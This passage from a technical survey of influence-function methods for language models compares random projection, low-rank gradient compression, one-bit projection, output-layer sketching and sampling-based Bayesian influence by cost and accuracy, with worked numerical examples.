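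A 10% error in distances can still be large for attribution, because most training examples are almost unrelated to the query. With 12,000 dimensions, the typical error in a cosine is about 0.009. Among a million unrelated examples, about 500 would then score above 0.03 by chance and rank above many examples whose true cosine is 0.03.

The projection also takes a lot of compute. A dense matrix with 12,000 rows and 7 billion columns has $8.4 \times 10^{13}$ entries, and applying it takes one addition per entry. That is about four times as much arithmetic as computing the gradient of a 512-token example.

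### TRAK

Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023) designed *TRAK* to match datamodels, an accurate but extremely slow method. Datamodels retrain a network on many random subsets of the training data, then fit a linear regression that predicts an output based on which examples each subset contained. This can take tens or hundreds of thousands of training runs.

TRAK replaces the retraining with a linear approximation of the network. Near the final weights, a classifier's output is roughly linear in the weights, so the network behaves like a logistic regression whose input features are its gradients. Statisticians have long had a formula for the effect of leaving one example out of a logistic regression. TRAK applies a simplified version of it to the projected gradients. If $\phi$ is the query's projected gradient, $\phi_i$ that of training example $i$, and $\Phi$ the matrix of all the training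 examples' projected gradients, the score is

$$\tau_i = \phi^\top(\Phi^\top\Phi)^{-1}\phi_i\,(1-p_i)$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability the model gives to the correct label of example $i$, so an example whose correct label the model already predicts confidently has almost no influence. TRAK then averages over a handful of trained models. On an image classifier and a BERT language model, it was as accurate as datamodels and 100 to 1,000 times faster.

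### Projecting each layer from both sides

The largest language model in those experiments had 300 million parameters. Two methods from 2024, LoGra by Choe and colleagues and TrackStar by Chang and colleagues, made projection affordable for larger models by treating each weight matrix separately. A layer with $I$ inputs and $O$ outputs has a gradient $G$ of size $O \times I$. Both methods multiply it by one small random matrix on each side:

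$$\tilde G = P_{\text{out}}^\top\,G\,P_{\text{in}} = (\delta Y\,P_{\text{out}})^\top(X\,P_{\text{in}})$$

The rows of $X$ are the layer's inputs at each token, and the rows of $\delta Y$ are the gradients at its outputs. The right-hand side projects both matrices before multiplying them, so the program never has to form the full gradient.

For a 4,096 by 4,096 layer and a projected gradient of 64 by 64, the two random matrices hold about 524,000 numbers, compared with 69 billion for a dense projection to the same size. The two-sided version also takes about 1/32 as many multiplications per token as forming the full gradient.

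LoGra scores examples with the damped influence formula, using the second-moment matrix of the projected gradients as the curvature. TrackStar also scales every gradient to the same length so that a few very large gradients can't dominate the ranking. It gives less weight to directions that all the queries share. GraSS, from 2025, speeds up the projection by skipping randomly chosen inputs and outputs of a layer.

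### Rank-one gradients

All these methods must still read the stored gradients from disk for every batch of queries. In *LoRIF*, Li, Le and colleagues (2026) timed this for GPT-2 small with 233,000 training examples and 1,000 queries. They reduced each dimension of every gradient matrix by a factor of 8, which left LoGra with 575 GiB of stored gradients. Scoring took 211 seconds, 96% of it spent loading data at about 3 GB per second.

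LoRIF compresses each projected gradient again by writing it as a product of two thin matrices:

$$\tilde G \approx u v^\top$$

With rank $c$, the matrices $u$ and $v$ each have $c$ columns. At rank one, a 64 by 64 gradient becomes two vectors of 64 numbers, which is 32 times smaller. LoRIF finds these vectors by power iteration, which starts from a random vector and repeatedly multiplies it by the gradient and its transpose until it aligns with the gradient's top singular vector. The dot product of two rank-one gradients is also quick to compute, because it equals $(u\cdot u')(v\cdot v')$.

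A gradient is a sum of one outer product per token, and these terms are similar enough that a low-rank approximation captures a good part of the sum. A rank-one approximation kept 30% to 39% of the squared size of the projected gradients in GPT-2 small and in OLMo-3-7B, an open language model, and 55% to 74% in the larger Apertus-70B.

### A smaller inverse

The second bottleneck is the curvature matrix, which is $D \times D$ for a layer whose projected gradient has $D$ entries. Reducing each side of GPT-2 small's larger layers by a factor of 4 gives $D$ = 147,456, and at four bytes per entry one such matrix takes up 87 GB.

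LoRIF instead keeps only the $r$ strongest directions of the matrix $G$ that holds all $N$ projected training gradients as rows. It finds them with a randomised singular value decomposition, which has four steps:

1. Multiply $G$ by about $r$ random vectors. The results mostly lie along the directions in which $G$ is largest.
2. Multiply the results by $GG^\top$ a few times, which makes the large directions stand out more. LoRIF does this three times.
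3. Compute perpendicular unit vectors that span the results.
4. Project $G$ onto those vectors and decompose the resulting small matrix exactly.

The program rebuilds the rows of $G$ from their factors in batches, so $G$ never has to fit in memory. The output is a matrix $V$ with $r$ columns and a diagonal matrix $\Sigma$ of singular values.

The curvature is then approximately $V\Sigma^2V^\top + \lambda I$, where $\lambda$ is the damping. The Woodbury identity gives the inverse of a simple matrix plus a low-rank one:

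$$(V\Sigma^2V^\top+\lambda I)^{-1} = \frac{1}{\lambda}I - \frac{1}{\lambda^2}V\Bigl(\Sigma^{-2}+\frac{1}{\lambda}I\Bigr)^{-1}V^\top$$

The only matrix left to invert is diagonal. A kept direction with singular value $\sigma$ gets the correct factor of $1/(\sigma^2+\lambda)$, while a discarded direction gets $1/\lambda$, as if it had no curvature. With damping $\lambda = 1$, discarding a direction with $\sigma^2 = 0.1$ changes its factor only from 0.91 to 1, but discarding one with $\sigma^2 = 4$ would change it from 0.2 to 1.

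The table gives the resources each method needs, up to constant factors, for $N$ training examples and $Q$ queries. For TRAK, $p$ is the number of parameters in the whole model and $k$ is the size of the projected gradient. The other two columns are for one layer, whose projected gradient is a $d_2 \times d_1$ matrix with $D = d_1d_2$ entries.

| | TRAK | LoGra and TrackStar | LoRIF |
|---|---|---|---|
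| Size of the projection matrices | $pk$ | $d_1I + d_2O$ | $d_1I + d_2O$ |
| Storage for the training gradients | $Nk$ | $ND$ | $Nc(d_1+d_2)$ |
| Memory for the inverse | $k^2$ | $D^2$ | $Dr$ |
| Time to build the inverse | $Nk^2 + k^3$ | $ND^2 + D^3$ | $NDc + NDr$ |
| Time to score the queries | $Qk^2 + NQk$ | $QD^2 + NQD$ | $rD(N+Q) + NQ\,(c^2(d_1+d_2)+r)$ |

### Speed and lost accuracy

In Li and colleagues' timing test, rank-one factors reduced LoGra's 211 seconds to 11, and adding the truncated decomposition reduced it to 7. (Their ablation study gives 72.7 seconds for what appears to be the same rank-one configuration with half as many queries, so the 11 seconds may depend on details of the implementation.)

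That thirtyfold speed-up assumes a fixed projection size, at which accuracy falls a lot. Rank-one factors alone lowered the linear datamodelling score (LDS), the rank correlation with retrained models, from 0.31 to 0.19. LoRIF compensates by using the saved space for a larger projection. The table compares the methods on GPT-2 small with 487 queries.

| Method | Each side divided by | Rank kept | LDS | Storage | Scoring time |
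|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoGra | 8 | full | 0.312 | 575 GiB | 211 s |
| LoRIF | 4 | 32 | 0.343 | 511 GiB | 287 s |
| LoGra | 16 | full | 0.214 | 144 GiB | 56 s |
| LoRIF | 4 | 1 | 0.207 | 17 GiB | 26 s |
| LoGra | 32 | full | 0.137 | 36 GiB | 16 s |
| LoRIF | 16 | 1 | 0.139 | 4 GiB | 3 s |
| EK-FAC | no projection | full | 0.394 | 2 GiB | 20 hours |

At equal accuracy, LoRIF needed about a ninth of LoGra's storage and was two to six times faster. But at the highest accuracy it was slower than LoGra, and preparing it took 6 hours instead of 37 minutes. GraSS scored only 0.10 when Li and colleagues gave it the same 17 GiB as LoRIF.

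The low-rank factors cause nearly all the loss in accuracy. Dividing each side by 4 and truncating the inverse, without factorising the gradients, gave an LDS of 0.388, almost as high as EK-FAC's. But the gradients filled 2,298 GiB, and scoring took 26 minutes.

Li and colleagues also ran LoRIF on Apertus-70B with 3.8 million fine-tuning examples. They couldn't retrain a model of that size, so they used the tail-patch score. To compute it, they trained the finished model for one step on the examples that a method ranked highest for a query, then measured how much the probability of the query's text rose. LoGra scored 0.18%, using 1,815 GiB and 1,088 seconds for 1,000 queries. A small LoRIF index scored 0.26% with 334 GiB and 223 seconds, and a larger one scored 0.39% with 1,335 GiB and 844 seconds. An AI judge rated LoRIF's top example completely irrelevant for 16% of the queries, compared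 with 41% for LoGra.

The score measures only the immediate effect of one training step, but it correlated with the LDS across methods on GPT-2 small. In a more direct test, Li and colleagues removed 50 examples one at a time from a set of 1,024 and retrained GPT-2 small with 50 random seeds. LoRIF's scores had a rank correlation of 0.40 with the measured effects, and LoGra's had 0.36.

For the 70-billion-parameter model, query time is a small part of the total. Building the larger LoRIF index took 200 hours on two H200 GPUs, 20 hours more than LoGra's, and its faster queries make up the difference only after 295 batches of 1,000 queries. Nearly all the time is spent computing gradients, which projection doesn't avoid. The examples had at most 512 tokens each, or about 2 billion in total. At the same rate, indexing a trillion tokens of pretraining data would take at least 200,000 GPU-hours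 and around 700 terabytes of storage.

### Preserving distances does not preserve an inverse

The Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma is about distances between gradients, but influence also depends on the inverse of the curvature matrix, which the projection changes too. *A Unified Theory of Random Projection for Influence Functions* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) shows when the projected score is still accurate.

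For example, suppose the curvature matrix $F$ is diagonal with entries 100 and 1, and the training and query gradients are both (0, 1). Without damping, the influence is $g^\top F^{-1}g' = 1$. If we project to a single number by adding the two coordinates, both gradients still have length 1, but the curvature becomes 100 + 1 = 101. The projected influence is therefore 1/101, about a hundred times too small. This happens because the gradients lie entirely in the flat direction, which the projection mixes with the steep one.

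Hu and colleagues proved that, without damping, a cleverer choice of $P$ can't avoid this. The projected score is correct for all gradients in the span of $F$ if and only if the projection keeps every direction in that span distinct, which requires $m$ to be at least the rank of $F$. With $m$ that large, a Gaussian projection gives the exact score with probability one. If $m$ is smaller, the relative error can't be bounded for all gradients at once.

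In a network with more parameters than training examples, the rank is usually about the number of examples. With a million examples, each projected gradient would therefore need about a million numbers, and the matrix to invert would have about a million rows. Hu and colleagues describe TRAK as using no damping, and they note Park and colleagues' finding that a larger projection did not always improve its results.

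### Effective dimension

Damping changes the requirement, because it makes the flattest directions nearly irrelevant to the inverse. Let $\mu_j$ be the eigenvalues of $F$ and $\lambda$ the damping. The effective dimension is

$$d_\lambda = \sum_j \frac{\mu_j}{\mu_j+\lambda}$$

An eigenvalue much larger than the damping counts as almost 1, and one much smaller counts as almost 0. The table shows this calculation for five eigenvalues.

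| Eigenvalue | Damping 0.1 | Damping 1 | Damping 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.999 | 0.990 | 0.909 |
| 10 | 0.990 | 0.909 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.909 | 0.500 | 0.091 |
| 0.1 | 0.500 | 0.091 | 0.010 |
| 0.01 | 0.091 | 0.010 | 0.001 |
| Effective dimension | 3.49 | 2.50 | 1.51 |

Adding a thousand eigenvalues of 0.0001 would raise the rank from 5 to 1,005, but with damping of 1, it would raise the effective dimension only from 2.5 to 2.6.

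Hu and colleagues proved that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the error is at most $\varepsilon$ for all gradients in the span of $F$ if

$$m \geq C\,\frac{d_\lambda+\log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

for some constant $C$. They also constructed matrices for which a Gaussian projection much smaller than $d_\lambda/\varepsilon^2$ fails, so no better general bound is possible for it.

The guarantee is weaker than it looks because the theorem measures error relative to each gradient's undamped influence on itself. Very strong damping makes every score tiny, so the error is tiny too. In the two-coordinate example, damping of 10 makes the true influence 1/11 (0.091) and the projected influence 1/111 (0.009). The error on the theorem's scale falls from 0.99 to 0.08, but the estimate is still only about a tenth of the true influence.

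On three small image classifiers trained on 5,000 examples each, the error began to fall once $m$ reached about the effective dimension. The error was smallest with strong damping, but the LDS was usually highest with intermediate damping. Hu and colleagues therefore recommend first choosing the damping by testing several values with a large projection, then setting $m$ to 10 to 100 times the effective dimension.

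Projecting from both sides, as LoGra does, needs more dimensions. Each of the two small matrices must be accurate to within $\varepsilon$ on its own, so each needs a size proportional to $1/\varepsilon^2$, and the stored gradient's size grows as $1/\varepsilon^4$. Halving the error takes 16 times as much storage instead of 4 times. The proof assumes that the curvature is a Kronecker product, and Hu and colleagues leave the extension to EK-FAC open.

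### Leakage from unseen queries

These guarantees cover only gradients in the span of $F$. When $F$ is the second-moment matrix of the training gradients, those gradients are in its span, but the gradient of a new query generally has a component orthogonal to all of them. This component doesn't affect the true influence, but it does affect the influence computed from projected gradients, because the projection mixes it with directions in the span.

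Suppose every training gradient lies along the first coordinate, so $F$ is diagonal with entries 1 and 0, and the damping is 1. A training example with gradient (1, 0) has no influence on a query with gradient (0, 1). If the projection adds the two coordinates, both gradients and the curvature become 1, so the influence score rises from 0 to $1/(1+1) = 0.5$, an effect Hu and colleagues call leakage.

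Leakage shrinks as $1/\sqrt{m}$, and the projection size needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of queries. However, the bound on leakage requires $m$ to exceed the rank of $F$, not just the effective dimension. The theory therefore doesn't guarantee that a projection far below the rank is safe for new queries, which are the usual case in attribution. The evidence that it is safe comes from experiments on the three image classifiers, where leakage fell quickly as the projection grew.

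### One bit per coordinate

A random projection is chosen without using the structure of the gradients. Heo, Rosser and Kim (2026), in *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs Through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection*, asked which $k$ numbers per example best preserve influence when the queries are not yet known. They first multiply each gradient by $H_\lambda^{-1/2}$, the inverse square root of the damped curvature, so that influence becomes an ordinary dot product. They then prove that, among linear methods, keeping the top $k$ principal components of the resulting vectors best preserves influence for the worst possible query of a given size.

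Computing those principal components for a large model takes too much compute, so their method, EOGP, approximates them. For each weight matrix, it keeps the EK-FAC directions with the largest eigenvalues, for example 262,144 of them, and then uses principal component analysis to reduce these to 2,048. Finally, it stores only the sign of each coordinate and one number for the coordinates' average size.

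Suppose the coordinates are (0.9, −0.2, 0.4, −0.5). EOGP stores their signs (+, −, +, −) and their average absolute value, 0.5. The query keeps its full precision. If the query is (2, −1, 1, 1), the exact score is 1.9 and the one-bit score is 0.5 × (2 + 1 + 1 − 1) = 1.5. On OLMo 2 7B, one-bit and 16-bit coordinates gave similar rankings for the same number of coordinates, so the 16-fold saving in storage can be used to keep more coordinates.

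On GPT-2, EOGP with 96 KB per example had a higher LDS than LoGra, GraSS and LoRIF with 1,536 KB. For OLMo 2 models with up to 32 billion parameters, Heo and colleagues measured agreement with EK-FAC's rankings instead of retraining. EOGP takes its directions from EK-FAC, which could give it an advantage on this measure, but it still did better than LoGra and GraSS after Heo and colleagues gave them the same curvature correction. On GPT-2, agreement with EK-FAC near the top of the ranking had a rank correlation of 0.95 with the LDS.

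For the 32-billion-parameter model, EOGP stores 115.6 KB per example, compared with 62.4 GB for the full gradient. Building the store takes 0.25 seconds per example on one B200 GPU, slightly less than with LoGra. A million examples would take about 69 hours and fill about 116 GB.

The matrices used to compute the principal components add much more than that. Each is about 1 GB, and the storage figure implies that the model has 448 of them, or roughly 480 GB in total. The compressed gradients take up more space than these shared matrices only when there are more than about four million examples.

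### Using only the output layer

Ran and colleagues' method, RISE, avoids the backward pass by using only the last weight matrix, which turns the final activation $h$ into a score for every word in the vocabulary. At each token, the gradient for this matrix is the outer product of $h$ and the prediction error $r$, both of which come from a forward pass. The error $r$ is the vector of predicted probabilities with 1 subtracted from the correct word's entry.

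The error vector has one entry per vocabulary word, but a few entries account for most of its squared norm. RISE keeps the entries for the most probable words and the correct one, then compresses them with CountSketch. This random projection assigns each entry to one of $K$ buckets at random, gives it a random sign, and adds up each bucket, so it takes one addition per nonzero entry. RISE also stores a second version of the error, based on the words' vectors in the output layer, so that a mistake about "cat" resembles a mistake about "kitten".

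Each example takes up $K_h(K_r+K_g)$ numbers, where $K_r$ and $K_g$ are the numbers of buckets for the two versions of the error and $K_h$ is the number of buckets for the activation. Building the index takes on the order of $T\,(S + d + K_h(K_r+K_g))$ operations per example on top of the forward pass, where $T$ is the number of tokens, $S$ the number of words kept and $d$ the width of the model.

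Ran and colleagues tested RISE on 5,000 examples, some of which contained the trigger word "Howdy!". With the 32-billion-parameter OLMo-3, the smallest RISE index occupied 6.2 MB and took 4.3 minutes to build, while TrackStar's occupied 1.1 GB and took 11 minutes. RapidIn, which compresses full gradients, ran out of memory. RISE also found the trigger examples much more reliably than TrackStar, with an average precision of 0.94 among the top ten, compared with 0.52.

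But finding a trigger word is an easy test for a method based on word predictions. The other two tasks were separating financial from medical text and finding well-written text among junk, and neither involved comparing the scores with the effect of removing examples. RISE also ignores curvature and every layer except the output layer. In the largest model, the output layer had 27.8 times the squared gradient of an average layer, but Ran and colleagues put its share of the total at about 30%. Leaving out the other 70% causes an error that a larger sketch wouldn't reduce, and this error could matter most for behaviour that depends on more than the choice of words.

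### A test with filtered training data

High scores on these benchmarks don't show that the retrieved examples taught the model the behaviour in question. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested this by controlling the training data. They removed every sentence they could find with a chosen property, such as a grammatical construction, then trained one GPT-2-style model on the full corpus and another on the filtered one, using up to 5.6 billion tokens. They kept only the queries that the first model got right and the second got wrong, so the removed sentences were very probably responsible for the difference. They then checked whether influence scores would find those sentences.

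They compared three methods on compressed gradients: plain cosine similarity, TrackStar, and K-FAC adapted to projected gradients. Each query was a pair of sentences, such as "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself", and they ranked training sentences by the difference in their influence on the two. For the largest models, the table gives the share of the top ten that were removed sentences, using the best result from the three methods.

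| Property | Share of the top ten |
|---|---|
| "There are few cars", not "There are all cars" | 86% |
| Word order in questions with "which" | up to 51% |
| Words such as "anymore" that need a negation | up to 51% |
| "Himself" and "herself" | 30% |
| Facts, mixed public-domain corpus | 35% |
| Facts, Wikipedia | 26% |

K-FAC did best on all four grammatical properties and TrackStar did best on facts, while plain cosine similarity was the weakest throughout. BM25, a keyword search that takes almost no compute, found the reflexive pronouns perfectly and matched the best method on questions, but did worse on everything else.

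Many of the other retrieved sentences were still relevant. "The boy hurt his knee" contains no reflexive pronoun, but it could help a model learn that "boy" goes with "himself". For facts, 66% of the sentences that K-FAC retrieved from Wikipedia mentioned only one of the two names involved, and 19% mentioned both. Very short fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." were also common, and some of them are included in those percentages. Sindlinger and colleagues blame the fragments on scaling all gradients to the same length, which gives a single name in a short sentence a lot of weight.

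The evidence about facts is weaker than the evidence about grammar. Removing the supporting sentences lowered accuracy on facts by less than four percentage points, and only 52 facts in one corpus and 261 in the other met the test for having been learned from those sentences. The study also used one random seed and one small architecture, and searched a sample of about five million sentences.

In a smaller comparison in the same study, Sindlinger and colleagues computed K-FAC scores for 16 queries per grammatical property in three ways. Two used random projections and agreed closely, with rank correlations of 0.90 to 0.97. The third kept the training gradients at full size and compressed only the queries, as Grosse and colleagues had done, and its correlation with the other two was between 0.20 and 0.75. The third method never had the highest share of correct sentences in its top ten, but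 it was within six percentage points of the highest. Projected and unprojected versions of the same formula can therefore order the training data quite differently and still find a similar number of relevant examples. The two projected versions may have used the same random matrices and so shared the same errors, which means their close agreement doesn't show that they are accurate. Repeating the projection with new random matrices would show how much of a ranking is noise.

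## Bayesian influence functions: covariance over sampled parameters

EK-FAC and most of the projection methods compute gradients at one setting of the parameters and correct them with an inverse curvature matrix. In *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2026) instead perturb the trained parameters at random many times and record the loss on each training example and each query after every perturbation. This requires neither the inverse matrix nor a separate gradient for each example. If the losses on two examples tend to rise and fall together, the model probably relies on the same parameters for both, so training more on one should help with the other.

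### Influence as a covariance

The Bayesian version of influence functions replaces the single best setting of the parameters with a probability distribution over settings, in which a lower training loss makes a setting more probable. Give each training example $k$ a weight $c_k$, normally 1, and let $\ell_k(w)$ be its loss at parameters $w$. With a prior $\pi(w)$, the distribution is

$$p(w) = \frac{1}{Z}\exp\Bigl(-\sum_k c_k\,\ell_k(w)\Bigr)\,\pi(w)$$

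where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The average of an output $f$ over this distribution is an integral of $f(w)\,p(w)$. Differentiating the exponential with respect to $c_i$ brings down a factor of $-\ell_i$, and differentiating $1/Z$ adds the product of the two averages:

$$\frac{\partial\,\mathbb{E}[f]}{\partial c_i} = -\mathbb{E}[f\,\ell_i] + \mathbb{E}[f]\,\mathbb{E}[\ell_i] = -\operatorname{Cov}(f,\ell_i)$$

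The influence of example $i$ on $f$ is therefore minus the covariance between $f$ and the example's loss. The identity is exact for this distribution and doesn't require the loss to have a unique minimum or an invertible Hessian.

In the earlier example of a model that learns the average of 100 numbers, a flat prior gives $\theta$ a normal distribution with mean 5 and variance 1/100. Near $\theta = 5$, the loss on the added number, 15, falls by 10 per unit increase in $\theta$, so its covariance with $\theta$ is −10 × 0.01 = −0.1. The influence is 0.1, which matches the classical formula.

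### When the covariance matches the damped formula

Sampling from the full distribution is infeasible for a large network, and researchers usually want to know about the particular model they trained. Kreer and colleagues therefore add a penalty for moving away from the trained parameters $w^*$:

$$p(w) \propto \exp\Bigl(-n\beta\,L(w) - \frac{\gamma}{2}\|w-w^*\|^2\Bigr)$$

Here $L$ is the average loss over the $n$ training examples. The inverse temperature $\beta$ sets how strongly the loss shapes the distribution, and the localisation strength $\gamma$ sets how close the draws stay to $w^*$.

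Suppose that $w^*$ is a minimum of $L$, that $L$ is quadratic over the range of the draws, and that $f$ and $\ell_i$ are linear there. The distribution is then normal, with covariance matrix $(n\beta H + \gamma I)^{-1}$, and

$$-\operatorname{Cov}(f,\ell_i) = -\frac{1}{n\beta}\,\nabla f^\top\Bigl(H+\frac{\gamma}{n\beta}I\Bigr)^{-1}\nabla \ell_i$$

Up to a constant factor, this is the classical influence formula with damping $\gamma/(n\beta)$. If $f$ and $\ell_i$ are also curved, the covariance has another term that depends on their Hessians. In the averaging example with a test loss of $\frac{1}{2}(\theta-6)^2$, that term changes the influence only from −0.1 to −0.10005, and it shrinks faster than the main term as the dataset grows.

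### Drawing the parameters

To draw from this distribution, Kreer and colleagues use stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which Welling and Teh introduced in 2011. It is gradient descent with added noise:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \frac{\epsilon}{2}\Bigl(\frac{n\beta}{m}\sum_{k\in B_t}\nabla\ell_k(w_t) + \gamma(w_t-w^*)\Bigr) + \sqrt{\epsilon}\,\xi_t$$

$B_t$ is a random batch of $m$ training examples, $\epsilon$ is the step size, and $\xi_t$ is a vector of independent standard normal numbers. Noise of this size balances the pull of the gradient. With small enough steps and enough time, the chain's samples approximately follow $p(w)$.

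The algorithm has five steps:

1. Start a chain at $w^*$.
2. Run every candidate training example and every query through the current model, and store the losses.
3. Compute the gradient on a random batch of training data and update the parameters.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for $T$ draws, discarding early ones if the chain needs time to settle.
5. Run $C$ chains in this way, then compute the covariance between the stored losses of each training example and each query over all $CT$ draws.

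An example's loss trace is the sequence of its losses across parameter draws. The table shows traces for a query and two training examples over five draws.

| Draw | Query | Example A | Example B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 6 |
| 2 | 2.3 | 1.4 | 3 |
| 3 | 1.9 | 1.0 | 3 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 5 |
| 5 | 1.8 | 0.6 | 3 |
| Mean | 2.1 | 1.1 | 4 |

For example A, multiplying each deviation from the mean by the query's deviation gives 0.01, 0.06, 0.02, 0.16 and 0.15, which add up to 0.40. Dividing by 4, one less than the number of draws, gives a covariance of 0.10, so A's influence on the query's loss is −0.10. Example B has a larger covariance, 0.125, but only because its loss varies more than A's. Dividing by the standard deviations turns the covariances into correlations of 0.95 for A and 0.30 for B. With five draws, a correlation of 0.30 could easily arise by chance.

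If the draws stay close to $w^*$, each entry of an example's loss trace is the dot product of the example's gradient with a random vector, plus a constant. The trace is then a random projection of the gradient, much like the ones TRAK stores, but computing it takes forward passes instead of a backward pass. With 2,000 independent draws, the typical error in a correlation between unrelated examples would be about 0.022.

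### Costs next to EK-FAC

In the table, $P$ is the number of parameters, $n$ the number of candidate training examples, and $q$ the number of queries. $N_{\text{draws}}$ is the total number of draws and $N_{\text{fit}}$ the number of examples used to fit EK-FAC. The sums run over weight matrices with $d_{\text{in}}$ inputs and $d_{\text{out}}$ outputs. All entries omit constant factors.

| | Sampled covariance | EK-FAC |
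|---|---|---|
| Time to prepare | none | $N_{\text{fit}}P + \sum(d_{\text{in}}^3+d_{\text{out}}^3)$ |
| Time to score | $N_{\text{draws}}(n+q)P$ | $nqP$ |
| Extra memory | $N_{\text{draws}}(n+q)$ | $\sum(d_{\text{in}}^2+d_{\text{out}}^2)$ |
| Sampling error | too few draws | too few fitting examples |
| Other error | a sampler that misses its target distribution | Kronecker and block structure |

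Kreer and colleagues timed the sampling method and EK-FAC on Pythia language models of increasing size, with 400 training sequences and 18 queries of 150 tokens each. They used 2,000 draws for sampling and a million examples to fit EK-FAC. On the largest models, sampling was about 100 times faster.

The formulas don't predict this. Sampling needs 2,000 × 418 = 836,000 sequence evaluations, and EK-FAC needs a million for the fit and 7,200 for the scores, so the two should take about the same time. Counting backward passes widens the gap to a factor of about six. The sampler's own updates use 64,000 gradients, so its total is equivalent to about a million forward passes. Fitting EK-FAC takes two rounds of forward and backward passes, equivalent to about six million forward passes.

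Kreer and colleagues attribute the slow fit to the cubic term, but for Pythia-2.8B the eigendecompositions should take less than 0.1% of the fit's arithmetic (though GPUs handle them inefficiently). A likelier cause is rotating each example's gradient for the eigenvalue correction, a step the formula omits. For a 10,240 by 2,560 feed-forward matrix, rotating one full gradient takes as much arithmetic as running 12,800 tokens through the matrix, or 85 sequences of 150 tokens. If the software does this for a million examples of that length, the fit takes roughly 85 times as much computation as the sampling, which is close to the measured gap. The software also moved part of the work to the CPU to save GPU memory, which would have slowed the fit further.

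The gap therefore depends heavily on the size of the fitting set. A million sequences of 150 tokens contain almost 15,000 times as many tokens as the widest layer has neurons. For MEMIT, ten times as many tokens as neurons was usually enough. EK-FAC's eigenvalues may need more, but if 10,000 sequences were enough, the fit would take a hundredth of the time and most of the gap would disappear.

Sampling also takes a lot of compute when there are many candidates, because each one needs a forward pass at every draw. By the counts above, EK-FAC starts to need less compute than sampling somewhere between 3,000 and 40,000 candidate sequences. For the 10 million sequences that Grosse and colleagues searched, 2,000 draws would take 20 billion forward passes, while computing each gradient once takes the equivalent of 30 million.

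Sampling needs much less storage than EK-FAC. The 836,000 losses fill about 3 megabytes, while EK-FAC's fit to Pythia-2.8B takes up 41 GiB on disk. Peak GPU memory was about the same for both. At two bytes per number, the covariances, eigenvectors and eigenvalues for all the weight matrices, including those in the attention layers, would occupy almost exactly 41 GiB. EK-FAC therefore seems to have covered the attention layers in this benchmark, although Kreer and colleagues list the exclusion of these layers as a limitation of the method.

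### Attribution from token to token

A forward pass gives a loss at every token, so the same draws can show how each training token affects each query token. In the benchmark, the 400 training sequences have 60,000 tokens and the queries have up to 2,700, which makes up to 162 million pairs. Computing all the covariances takes less arithmetic than one more forward pass through Pythia-2.8B.

Researchers normally use EK-FAC to measure the effect of each training token on the query as a whole. Measuring its effect on each query token separately would require a gradient for each query token. At two bytes per parameter, 2,700 uncompressed gradients of a model with 2.8 billion parameters would fill about 15 terabytes.

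With 5,000 draws on Pythia-2.8B, the strongest correlations linked words with similar meanings, such as "She" with the French "elle", "3" with "three", and "objectives" with "goals". Some high correlations could still be accidental, since even with 2,000 independent draws, the largest correlation among 162 million unrelated pairs would be about 0.13 by chance. For whole sequences, neither method found training examples with an obvious connection to a query about an AI assistant's goals, perhaps because there were only 400 to choose from.

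### Retraining experiments

Retraining the larger Pythia models used in the speed test would have taken too much compute, so Kreer and colleagues measured accuracy separately on two much smaller models, using the linear datamodelling score (LDS).

The first model was an image classifier with two million parameters, trained on CIFAR-10. It was retrained on 100 random subsets of the data, and the experiment was repeated with five seeds. Sampling with 400 draws did about as well as EK-FAC, slightly better with few candidate images and slightly worse with many. Both did better than TRAK and plain dot products of gradients, though TRAK normally averages over several models and here used only one. EK-FAC was about five times faster than sampling.

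The scores varied substantially between seeds, while the methods largely agreed within each seed. The LDS formula that Kreer and colleagues print ranks the queries within each retrained model, whereas the standard score ranks the retrained models for each query. Some images are harder than others regardless of the training subset, so if the code follows the printed formula, a method could score well partly by identifying the hard images.

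The second model was Pythia-14M, fine-tuned on Wikipedia text, with 4,096 candidate sequences and 256 queries.

| Method | LDS | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC | 0.221 | 0.125 |
| Dot products of gradients | 0.198 | 0.109 |
| Sampled covariance | 0.110 | 0.112 |

The 0.110 was the best result of a wide search over sampler settings, but dot products scored 0.198. Very strong localisation makes the damping so large that curvature no longer matters, and the covariance formula then reduces to a dot product of gradients. Apart from differences in normalisation, perfect sampling with strong localisation should therefore have matched the dot-product score. The shortfall probably came from the sampler, as Kreer and colleagues also believe.

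Sampling has matched EK-FAC's accuracy only on a model where it was slower. Nobody has measured its accuracy on the models where it was much faster. A retraining test on a language model of intermediate size, say a few hundred million parameters, would show whether sampling can match EK-FAC's accuracy while running much faster.

### Step size, temperature and localisation

SGLD draws from the intended distribution only with very small steps and long chains. In the speed test, the localisation term of a plain SGLD update moved the parameters 0.075% of the way back toward $w^*$ at each step. In directions where the loss is flat, a chain would need about 1,300 steps to lose most of its correlation with its earlier position, but each of the four chains ran for only 500, so the 2,000 draws were far from independent. Kreer and colleagues found that scaling the step size separately for each parameter,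 as the optimiser RMSprop does, gave better results over a wider range of settings.

Chains that haven't settled also bias the estimates. They start at the trained parameters, where losses are low, so at first the losses on most examples rise together. This makes even unrelated examples positively correlated. Discarding the early draws reduces this bias, but the speed test used them all.

The usual convergence proofs for such samplers don't apply to neural networks, whose losses have many flat directions. *From Global to Local* (2025) tests samplers on deep linear networks, where one property of the loss surface around the trained parameters has a known value. The samplers recovered useful information about that property even without a convergence guarantee, and SGLD with RMSprop scaling did best.

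Temperature and localisation are part of the definition of the influence, as damping is for EK-FAC. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, $\gamma/(n\beta)$ was 50, while EK-FAC's damping was $10^{-8}$, so the two methods' similar scores don't show that they computed the same quantity. The LDS on the CIFAR-10 model stayed about the same over a wide range of settings as long as the chains converged, but on Pythia-14M it was sensitive to the settings.

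The two methods can give the same influence opposite signs. For a photo of a lemon, training on oranges helps according to sampling but hurts according to EK-FAC. Kreer and colleagues suggest that both may be right at different scales, because oranges could help the model recognise fruit in general but make it harder to tell lemons from oranges. They could test this by varying the temperature, but haven't yet done so.

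### Does sampling add anything beyond curvature?

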